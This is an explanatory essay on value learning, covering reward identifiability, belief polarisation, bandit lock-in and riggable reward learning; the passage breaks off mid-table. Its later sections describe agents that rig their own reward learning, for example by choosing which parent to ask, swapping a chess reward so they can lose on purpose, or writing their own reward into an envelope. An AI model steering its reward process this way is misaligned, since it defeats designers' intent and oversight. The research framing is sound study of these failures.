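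Raters who never make errors reveal less about their values than raters who sometimes do. If error-free raters always prefer A to B and B to C, their choices fit scores of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C as well as scores of 10, 1 and 0. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5 on average, so B is better than the coin toss under the first set of scores and worse under the second. Noisy raters' choices would show which set is right, because they would choose A over B about 73% of the time if the difference were 1 point and nearly always if it were 9. But this works only if their errors follow the assumed formula exactly, and there is little reason to expect that of real raters.

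### When new environments remove the ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside the harmless ambiguity about the scale and zero point of a person's rewards, which they call representational. They call the rest experimental, because an observer can reduce it by watching the person in other environments. But no experiment can rule out that the person is indifferent to everything, since any behaviour would then be optimal.

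Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can identify rewards quickly if it chooses the tasks itself. Each state has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, except for a reference state worth 0. In every other state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state, and the learner can add a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person leaves when the bonus is 0, the state's own reward is at most 0. A bonus of 0.5 then shows whether the reward is above or below −0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining range for every state at once, so ten demonstrations are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.001. Two learners that run this procedure will reach the same values even if they began with very different guesses.

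Most learners cannot choose their tasks. If they keep seeing the same task, they may never identify the reward function, but Amin and colleagues show that they can still learn to act well. A person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the learner's plan is worse than the best plan by more than ε. With d unknown reward values, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, whatever tasks arrive. Two learners can therefore stop needing correction while their reward functions still differ. An unfamiliar task may expose the difference, but the bound limits how often this can happen.

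*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two environments are typically enough if the person is noisily rational and the noise level is known. Suppose one environment has ten states with four actions each, which makes 40 unknown rewards. The four choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only three are independent, giving 30 numbers in total. The ten missing numbers are the values of the states, or how much reward the person expects from each state onwards. Any ten values fit the data, and each choice of values gives a different reward function.

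Watching the same person in a second environment gives another set of choice probabilities. Comparing the two sets produces 40 equations for 20 unknowns, which are ten values for each environment. If the environments differ enough in where actions lead, or in how much weight later rewards get, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant. Small errors in the measured probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards when the environments are nearly alike.

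In the vaccination example, it would help to watch a less patient person who wants the same things as Miriam but counts later rewards at 0.3 of their value. If both want to stay healthy, going is worth −4 + 0.3 × 10 = −1 to the less patient person, who will usually stay at home. If both simply like being vaccinated, going is worth 5, and this person will usually go. The test assumes that the two people share a reward function. In larger problems, the data can cast doubt on this assumption if no single reward function fits both people.

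Cao and colleagues also point out that many existing methods resolve the ambiguity by tacitly assuming that people care only about immediate rewards. Such a method would infer that Miriam likes being vaccinated, so two learners that used it would agree on a wrong answer.

Combining different kinds of data can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't, together they leave less ambiguity than either does alone. Miriam's orders don't show whether she prefers fish or meat, but asking her to score each dinner would. However, within a single environment, most of the sources they studied fail to distinguish many of the same reward functions, so they see more promise in data from several environments. The comparisons between unflattering truths and flattering falsehoods helped for a similar reason, since they put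 the raters in a situation missing from the earlier data.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

All these results assume a known relationship between what people want and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, at least one planner connects the two, such as one that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

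This also undermines the test for truth and flattery. Suppose raters choose the flattering falsehood over the unflattering truth 73% of the time. They may value the flattering answer 1 point more than the truthful one. Or they may value the truthful answer 1 point more, but have a weakness for flattery that adds 2 points to the flattering answer when they choose. Both accounts predict 73%, but the truthful answer would serve the raters better only under the second. Watching the raters in more environments doesn't solve the general problem, because for each reward function there is still a planner that fits their behaviour in every environment.

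A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit:

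- The person wants nothing, and the planner ignores rewards.
- The person gets a reward for doing whatever they actually do, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing whatever they actually do, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of a person from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, the program predicts the same behavior and is only slightly longer.

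Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such people would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

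A learner that is wrong about what people value could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the shortfall from the best achievable outcome. Whatever a learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The learner can't exclude that reward function, because people's behaviour doesn't rule out any.

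They think a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these, but they hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will settle the rest. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

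That agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Two learners that take their normative assumptions from different groups could therefore keep disagreeing no matter how much behaviour they observe.

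De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic, because an observer usually already knows something about a person. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies will favour the second explanation. One value can also be evidence for another. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because the stranger presumably wants to stay healthy.

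This is how people usually understand each other, and it makes the absurd explanations seem much less of a problem. But it relies on prior knowledge of Ben's tastes and on the assumption that people mostly choose sensible means to their ends. De Font-Reaulx therefore offers a good candidate for a normative assumption, but doesn't show that a learner can do without one.

Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the biases and the reward function in two separate steps, but they ran into significant practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The same paper describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

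### What a slightly wrong model of people does

Skalse and Abate also ask which errors in the model of human behaviour are harmless. If the learner uses the standard model, in which people are noisily rational, it can assume the wrong noise level and still rank all courses of action correctly, because its rewards are only too large or too small by a constant factor. If it only needs to find the best course of action, any other pattern of mistakes is also harmless as long as people choose the best action most often. Raters who want truth but usually choose flattery don't meet this condition. If the learner instead assumes that people always act optimally, no error in that assumption is harmless.

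The standard models can also fail badly if they are even slightly wrong about how much people discount later rewards. Miriam's original rewards were −4 for the trip and 10 for a healthy winter. If Φ is −1,000 for being vaccinated, they become −904 and 1,010. If she counts later rewards at 0.9, going is worth 5 under both reward functions, so she behaves the same way under either. At 0.89, going is worth 4.9 under the original rewards but −5.1 under the new ones. A learner that assumes 0.89 draws the same conclusion from her behaviour in both cases, so its advice must be wrong for one of them.

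Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are possible however small the error in the discount rate or about where actions lead. These are worst-case results. Hardly anyone would consider a trip to the clinic 904 points bad and a healthy winter 1,010 points good, and a learner with a sensible prior would give such numbers very little weight. But that learner would be relying on its prior to avoid the failure, because the data fit both sets of rewards equally well.

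Skalse and Abate also find that a tiny change in a person's behaviour can lead to a completely different inferred reward function. A rater who chooses truth 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who chooses flattery 50.1% of the time, yet their preferences are opposite. This is less worrying than it sounds because the proof relies on people who barely care either way. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such cases by setting a minimum size for the rewards.

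More ordinary errors can still leave learners disagreeing about what a person values. Most models assume that people discount later rewards by the same factor for each period of delay, but behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply. Suppose two learners both know that Miriam loses 4 points by making the trip and see her go 73% of the time, which implies that going is worth 1 point more to her than staying. The first learner assumes that she discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 and infers that a healthy winter is worth 5.6 points to her. The second assumes a factor of 0.3 and infers 16.7 points.

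Both learners will predict Miriam's choices perfectly as long as the timing stays the same. If the benefit came one period later, the first learner would value the trip at 0.5 points and still recommend it, while the second would value it at −2.5 points and advise her to stay home. Watching her choose between benefits with different delays would reveal the disagreement, but watching her make the original choice for many more winters would not.

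## Why can the same evidence drive learners apart?

The learners who disagree about how much Miriam values her health don't move further apart as they watch her, but people who see the same evidence sometimes seem to. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and both groups reported becoming more convinced of their own side.

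### The death penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study's methods. The students rated the shift in their own views on a scale from −8 to 8. By the end, supporters reported an average shift of 1.5 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported an average shift of 1.7 points against it.

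The two groups also disagreed about the quality of the studies. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it as 1.8 points worse. The psychologists Ross and Anderson later wrote that such behaviour was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people and found the same pattern, with larger shifts of 2.6 points among supporters and 3.1 among opponents. But they doubt that the evidence pushed anyone apart.

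One reason is that people were rating their own change of mind. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also saw polarisation in the changes people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's views before and after the evidence has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, did find that mixed evidence occasionally makes moderate views extreme, but also that some apparent polarisation comes from neutral people settling on a moderate position.

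The other reason is that the original experiment had no control group. Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different combinations of studies for and against deterrence, and measured support for the death penalty on a seven-point scale before and after. According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, 686 people took part. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour would raise support by an estimated 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The separate estimates for opponents were too small to distinguish from zero, but they didn't show opinion moving against the evidence. Two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, gave similar results.

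These averages make it doubtful that people usually react against evidence, though they can't rule out that some people do. The experiment remains useful because it raised the question of whether two perfectly rational learners could disagree more after seeing the same evidence. The answer doesn't depend on how those 48 students really changed.

### How Bayesian learners can move apart

Nielsen and Stewart show that the same evidence could drive learners apart, using an example about two polling experts, here called Kim and Lee. Four candidates are running for office, Ash and Birch from one party and Cole and Dunn from the other. Each party holds a primary to choose its nominee. Kim puts the chances of winning the general election at 2/12 for Ash, 3/12 for Birch, 4/12 for Cole and 3/12 for Dunn. Lee puts them at 6/12 for Ash, 1/12 for Birch, 3/12 for Cole and 2/12 for Dunn. Kim therefore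 gives Ash and Birch's party a 5/12 chance of winning, while Lee gives it 7/12.

Then Ash and Cole win their primaries. Kim had put Ash's odds against Cole at 2 to 4, so Kim's probability that Ash's party will win falls from 5/12 to 1/3. Lee had put the odds at 6 to 3, so Lee's probability rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Their estimates move in opposite directions because Kim thinks the party has nominated its weaker candidate, while Lee thinks it has nominated its stronger one. Both experts followed Bayes' rule, and neither started with an extreme opinion.

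Nielsen and Stewart also give the exact condition for this. Let A be the claim in question and E the evidence. The less confident learner becomes less confident still, and the more confident learner more so, exactly when

P₁(E | A) / P₁(E | not A) < 1 < P₂(E | A) / P₂(E | not A)

where P₁ belongs to the less confident learner and P₂ to the more confident one. Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Kim's likelihood ratio is 0.7 and Lee's is about 1.43.

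If two learners agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, so their beliefs always move in the same direction. The gap between their probabilities can still widen for a while. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, for example, moves one learner from 1% to 9% and another from 10% to 53%. More evidence of that kind brings both close to certainty.

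In a more extreme example from the same paper, based on a coin toss, the learners start out agreeing on the question of interest. The example also works with a feedback form that lets a user rate an answer 1 or 2 without showing which is better. Two learners both think there is a 50% chance that the user liked the answer, and both think the user is equally likely to enter 1 or 2, whichever way the scale runs. One learner is 90% sure that 1 means "good", and the other is 90% sure that it means "bad". When the user enters 1, the first learner becomes 90% sure that the user liked the answer, and the second becomes 90% sure that the user didn't. If the user had entered 2, they would have ended up just as far apart, with their positions reversed, but labeling the numbers would have prevented the disagreement in both cases.

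### Can this explain the psychology experiments?

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) think that some people who polarise may be reasoning this way. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

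Jern and colleagues generalise this with Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which things influence which. They assume two people agree on the diagram and on the probabilities attached to its arrows, and differ only in their priors about the roots, the factors with no arrow leading into them. They check every suitable diagram with a hypothesis, a piece of data and at most one further factor. If the roots can affect the data only through the hypothesis, both people must move in the same direction. If something else also affects the data, such as who is playing white, they can move in opposite directions, either apart or closer together. Every diagram that allows one of these movements also allows the other, whereas many psychologists had thought that people could rationally move towards each other from opposite sides but never away from each other.

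One of their diagrams fits the death penalty experiment. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't, and also thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with him. Both assume that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the experts' consensus is right, but only 50% if it is wrong, because researchers' biases then work against the truth.

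A given pair of opposite results has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the expert consensus is wrong and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if it is right, so two studies that disagree are evidence that the consensus is wrong. Alice believes that the experts mostly deny deterrence, so for her this is evidence for deterrence. Her probability for deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

This account depends heavily on the assumption that each person expects the experts to disagree with them. If Alice and Bob each think there is an 80% chance that the experts agree with them, the same two studies lower Alice's belief from 80% to 69% and raise Bob's from 20% to 31%. Jern and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes overestimate how unusual their opinions are, but nobody asked the Stanford students what they thought experts believed.

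Their other account doesn't need this assumption. In it, people have opinions about how strong the deterrent effect is, on a scale from 1 to 4, and call the death penalty effective if the strength is 3 or 4. Alice thinks the most likely strength is 4, and Bob thinks it is 1. They then see two studies, one pointing to 1 and the other to 4. Alice finds it easier to believe that the study pointing to 1 was a fluke, so her probability that the death penalty is effective rises from 80% to 85%. Bob finds it easier to believe that the study pointing to 4 was a fluke, so his probability falls from 20% to 15%.

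Jern and colleagues claim only that the data can't rule out either of these ways of reasoning. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Polarisation also doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the three diagrams that allow polarisation, between 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs moved apart.

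They also tested whether people respond to background beliefs as the theory predicts. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four fictional diseases were, two in each of two classes. The participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, saw two contradictory test results and judged again. In one condition, one test pointed to a very common disease and the other to a very rare one, so a Bayesian would dismiss the test that pointed to the rare one and become more confident. Among participants who first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests didn't favour either class. In another condition, where a Bayesian would become less confident, 63% did, compared with 39% in the control condition.

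So people's background beliefs affected which way their confidence shifted, but many people didn't do what the theory recommends. When people weren't prompted to compare the tests, the most common response in the condition designed to raise confidence was to become less confident.

Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that such accounts also can't explain polarisation that people can predict. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Kim, for instance, began with a probability of 5/12 for Ash's party and thought the news about Ash and Cole had a 50% chance of arriving. The news would lower that probability to 1/3 and its absence would raise it to 1/2, which average to 5/12. Yet *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* observes that people can often use their social and professional circles to predict how their opinions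 will develop. Dorst argues that such polarisation can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

The same test applies to a value learner. If it expects, by its own probabilities, to become more confident of some conclusion on average, it isn't a standard Bayesian learner. The designers of a perfectly Bayesian learner may still be able to predict where it will end up, because they may know things it doesn't, such as what people really want.

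### When the meaning of the evidence stays uncertain

More evidence would end many of these disagreements. Kim and Lee will agree on election night, and Alice and Bob can settle theirs by asking who is playing white. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that disagreement can last forever if learners are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

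In the simplest version of their model, the world is in state A or state B, and two learners see the same endless sequence of signals, each either a or b. Signal a is supposed to be more common in state A. In value learning, A could mean that people want truth and B that they want flattery. Signal a would then be a rater choosing a true, unflattering answer over a false, flattering one. This is an interpretation, since Acemoglu and colleagues write about economics and don't discuss raters or AI systems.

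If the learners know exactly how often each kind of person chooses the true answer, every choice multiplies their odds by a known amount, and their priors wash out. Acemoglu and colleagues instead give each learner a spread of probability over the possible rates. Let f_A(ρ) be the density that a learner gives to a long-run share ρ of true answers if people want truth, and f_B(ρ) the density if they want flattery. With endless data, both learners find out ρ exactly, and each one's probability that people want truth approaches

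1 / (1 + (π_B / π_A) × (f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)))

where π_A and π_B are the learner's prior probabilities for truth and flattery. In other words, the final odds on truth are the prior odds times f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ). An endless sequence of choices ends up counting as a single piece of evidence, the share ρ. If that evidence has only finite strength, the priors never wash out completely. If the learners also have different densities, they interpret the same share differently.

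Suppose one learner expects people to choose the true answer about 70% of the time if they want truth and about 30% if they want flattery. Another expects about 72% and 28%. Each is 99% sure that the actual rate is within half a percentage point of what it expects. It gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the choices are uninformative, in which case any rate is equally likely whatever people want. The first learner starts with a 1/3 probability that people want truth, and the second starts with 2/3. The table shows their probabilities after unlimited data.

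| Share of true answers chosen | 70% learner | 72% learner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 99.9% | 67% | 33 points |
| 72% | 33% | over 99.9% | 67 points |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 67% | 67 points |
| 28% | 33% | under 0.1% | 33 points |
| Outside both learners' expected ranges | 33% | 67% | 33 points |

If the share is 70%, it matches the 70% learner's prediction, and that learner becomes almost certain that people want truth. The 72% learner infers that the choices are uninformative and returns to its prior. No share brings the two learners' beliefs much closer than 1/3, and the smallest possible gap approaches 1/3 as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

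Before any data arrive, each learner is about 99% sure that it will find out what people want and that the other won't. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem still holds, because both learners come to predict that 70% of future choices will be for the true answer. As with the length rule and the fact rule, the lasting disagreement is about what the choices mean, but here a tiny doubt about their meaning is enough to cause it.

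Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which the learners know the rates can be turned into one like this by an arbitrarily small change. They don't prove that every small doubt has this effect. In this example, the evidence drives the learners apart only if they have both some doubt about the signals and different expectations. If both expected 70%, they would interpret the evidence in the same way and both become almost certain.

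### A long period of agreement before the split

The learners may also seem to have converged long before they split. Suppose exactly 70% of choices are for the true answer at every stage. After 1,000 choices, both learners assign a probability of more than 99.9% to people wanting truth, because 1,000 choices are too few to clearly distinguish 70% from 72%. After 10,000 choices, the 70% learner's probability is still above 99.9%, but the 72% learner's has dropped to about 92%. After 20,000, the 72% learner's is back to 67%.

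Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this middle period can last for any number of observations. If the learners would agree when they had no doubt about the signals, a small enough doubt keeps them as close as one likes for that long. This complicates the test of adding data to see whether a gap keeps shrinking, because a gap that has nearly closed can open again. However, a value learner that stops after 1,000 choices would never reach the split.

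### Do realistic learners behave like this?

The 72% learner is strange because it treats a share of 72% as near-proof that people want truth and a share of 70% as no evidence at all. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also consider smoother beliefs, in which each learner has a best guess about the rate and gives less probability to rates further from it. Whether disagreement survives as the learners become surer of their best guesses depends on how quickly the probability falls in the tails, far from the guess.

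Suppose two learners both start with a 50% probability that people want truth rather than flattery. The first predicts a share of 60% if people want truth and 40% if they want flattery, while the second predicts 80% and 20%. The observed share is 60%. The first learner now assigns a probability of nearly 100% to people wanting truth. The second learner's prediction is wrong either way, by 20 points if people want truth and by 40 points if they want flattery.

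With polynomial tails, the probability of an error falls in proportion to some power of its size. If that power is 2, an error twice as large is a quarter as probable, so the 80% learner's odds on the truth are 4 to 1, or 80%. Making this learner surer of its best guess doesn't change those odds, because both errors become less probable by the same factor. The two learners began in complete agreement, but after unlimited shared evidence they are 20 points apart.

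If the learner uses a normal distribution, which has much thinner tails, the larger error becomes far less believable than the smaller one as the learner grows surer of its guess. The 80% learner's odds on truth are about 400 to 1 when the standard deviation is 10 points and about 26 billion to 1 when it is 5. The disagreement therefore disappears as the uncertainty shrinks. Exponential tails have the same effect.

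The t-distribution has polynomial tails, and it arises when someone assumes a normal distribution but is unsure of its variance. A learner that doubts its own account of how reliable people are could easily end up with such tails. But the amount of disagreement depends on how far apart the best guesses are. With guesses of 70% and 72% and the same polynomial tails, the surprised learner would be 99.8% sure that people want truth, and the disagreement would hardly matter.

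Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that a learner should be able to doubt its signals. In their example, a university president deciding on a promotion has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers in that journal would be impressive, but one with 2,000 would make the president doubt the journal's description. Similarly, if 99.9% of a system's ratings were positive, a sensible learner might suspect that people were clicking a default button. Two learners with different ideas of what is suspicious could draw different conclusions from the same ratings.

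Developers could guarantee agreement by giving both learners the same firm assumptions. For example, both might be certain that people who want truth choose it at least 55% of the time and that people who want flattery choose truth at most 45% of the time. But neither learner could then recognise raters who want truth but usually choose flattery. Gathering separate evidence about the raters would probably be better, for instance by including comparisons where the developers already know what the raters want.

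### Learners who misread or distrust evidence

All the learners so far follow Bayes' rule. Other models produce lasting division by changing how learners treat evidence that conflicts with their views.

In 1999 the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag published a model of confirmation bias in which a learner that favours one hypothesis sometimes unknowingly misreads contrary evidence as support. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour the true hypothesis, and a learner misreads a quarter of those that go against its current view. If it favours the false hypothesis, it correctly counts 40% of the comparisons as support and misreads another 15% as support, for a total of 55%. More data will then tend to strengthen its mistake.

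If this learner starts out undecided and reads evidence correctly whenever it is undecided, it has a 17.5% chance of ending up certain of the false hypothesis. Two such learners can see the same comparisons and become certain of opposite hypotheses, because they misread different comparisons. This can't happen if they misread less than a sixth of contrary evidence, since the true hypothesis then gains support on average whichever one they favour. When the evidence is clearer, a learner has to misread more of the contrary evidence to stay wrong.

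In other models, learners listen only to some of their peers. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, study groups whose members hold opinions between 0 and 1. At each step, each member adopts the average of all opinions within a certain distance of their own, including their own. Suppose four people start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and listen only to opinions within 0.25. After one step, two are at 0.15 and two at 0.85, and they stay there. If they listened to everyone, all four would be at 0.5 after one step.

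Nobody in that model has any evidence, so nothing pulls the groups together once they stop listening to each other. In a 2006 version, Hegselmann and Krause added a true opinion that attracts some or all of the members. If every member is pulled even slightly towards the truth, they all eventually reach it. Evidence may not always have this effect, since the pull in this model acts on everyone at all times, whatever they currently believe.

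*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) presents a model in which members of a group share real evidence and still divide. Each member repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is known to succeed half the time. The other succeeds slightly more often, but the members know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the first. They all want the same thing, and they report their results to each other honestly. But the more someone's beliefs differ from their own, the less they trust that person's results.

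Discounting evidence because of its source is enough to produce stable camps, and it usually makes the group's beliefs less accurate. The sceptics stop trying the better action, so their only evidence about it comes from people they distrust. They would discount even a result that supports their own view if it came from the other camp, whereas Rabin and Schrag's learners misread results that conflict with their beliefs.

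O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to a dispute over Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that patients need long-term treatment. Most doctors disagree and point to randomised trials in which long-term antibiotics showed no benefit. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies. But many mainstream doctors regard their opponents as quacks, many of whom think industry interests bias the mainstream research.

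O'Connor and Weatherall argue that such distrust is justifiable, because scientists have to judge whose work is reliable, but they don't claim that it is fully rational. The problem is using agreement to measure reliability. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes simulations of the same kind of model in which members treat everyone's evidence alike and update by Bayes' rule. When all members could see each other's results, these groups always reached consensus.

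A value learner could have the same problem when it has to decide which raters to trust. Suppose half of the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. A learner that already favours short answers, and treats disagreement with its own predictions as a sign of carelessness, will gradually stop using ratings from people who prefer long ones. A learner that starts out favouring long answers will do the reverse. Both would have more reason to keep using those ratings if they judged raters by something other than agreement, such as whether a rater gives the same verdict when shown the same pair of answers twice.

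## What happens when the learner's own actions shape its evidence?

A learner that ignores some raters could go back to their ratings later, but many learners never collect some of the evidence, because their actions determine what they observe.

### Giving up on the better option

Suppose a system gives either a long or a short answer to each question, and the user approves or doesn't. The system starts with the correct approval rate for long answers, which is 50%. The rate for short answers is either 60% or 40%, and the system initially assigns equal probability to each. Economists and computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it.

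Each approval of a short answer multiplies the odds that short answers are better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each disapproval divides them by 1.5. Suppose the system values an approval on each question at 0.9 times an approval on the question before. Its best policy is to try short answers until disapprovals outnumber approvals by two, and to give only long answers from then on. By that point, its probability that short answers are better has fallen to 31%. Even if short answers are better, the system has a (2/3)² = 44% chance of eventually giving up on them. It then gets no more evidence about them, so its probability stays at 31%.

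Two copies of this system with the same prior can therefore end up with different habits through luck alone. The prior matters too. A system that starts 69% sure that short answers are better has only a 20% chance of wrongly giving up on them, while one that starts at 30% never tries them. Giving more weight to future approvals lowers the risk of wrongly giving up but doesn't eliminate it. If the undecided system values each approval at 0.99 times the one before, it keeps trying short answers until disapprovals outnumber approvals by six, and its chance of wrongly giving up is still 9%.

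Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a shop can get stuck in the same way when it doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Even if the shop follows the best possible policy, it may settle on the worse price and never learn that the other is better.

A designer can prevent this by requiring the system to give short answers to at least 1% of questions indefinitely. Every copy then collects unlimited evidence about both styles and learns which is better. If short answers turn out to be worse, the system loses about one approval per thousand questions. Refusing the requirement would still be the better choice under the system's own objective, which gives the distant future too little weight for the extra evidence to make up for that loss.

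### Learning a value or choosing it

The system in the bandit problem always has the same goal of getting approval. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that has to learn its goal while pursuing it. The agent's history h is the full sequence of its actions and observations. A learning process ρ is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) for each complete history. The agent tries to score as highly as possible on whichever reward function it ends up with.

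Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and chooses by asking one parent. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child scores 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's. Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose first that the parents agree, and the child thinks they are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives probabilities to the reward functions in each possible world μ, such that

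P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions can affect what it finds out about the world, but not which reward function is right in that world.

If the parents answer independently and all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a process unriggable if the expected reward function, the probability-weighted average of the possible ones, is the same whatever the agent plans to do. In this example, that average is always an even mix of the two possible reward functions.

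The child can still influence the result. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career. No fixed rule η can describe this. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, whatever the father would say, so η must make banking right even in the world where he would say "doctor". But a child who asks the father in that same world becomes certain of medicine, so η would have to make medicine the right career there too.

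Finally, suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother because that leads to the higher score. This would be true even if asking her lost the child one point under both reward functions, since the child would still score 9 rather than 1. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father would have scored one point more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

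Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, defined on a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same expected reward function after every history. The agent's best behaviour is therefore the same under both processes.

The substitute reward functions can be strange. When the parents answer independently, the world where both say "banker" gets 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's, which seems an odd account of what two parents who both recommend banking want for their child. Each world where they disagree gets an even mix of the two reward functions. If the mother says "banker", the average over the father's possible answers is exactly the banker's reward function.

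An unriggable process can also produce bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent scores a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it scores a point if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can expect a higher score if it makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

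Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the right reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For example, suppose an agent must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. It can write its own and put it in the envelope. If it must instead maximise the reward function that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering.

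They tested this in a small grid world. An agent can walk to the father, who is one square away, or to the mother, who is two squares away in the other direction. It can also collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step lowers the score by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defines the right career. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and stays undecided if it asks neither. The table shows what the agents learned to do and their expected scores if the mother is right.

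| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
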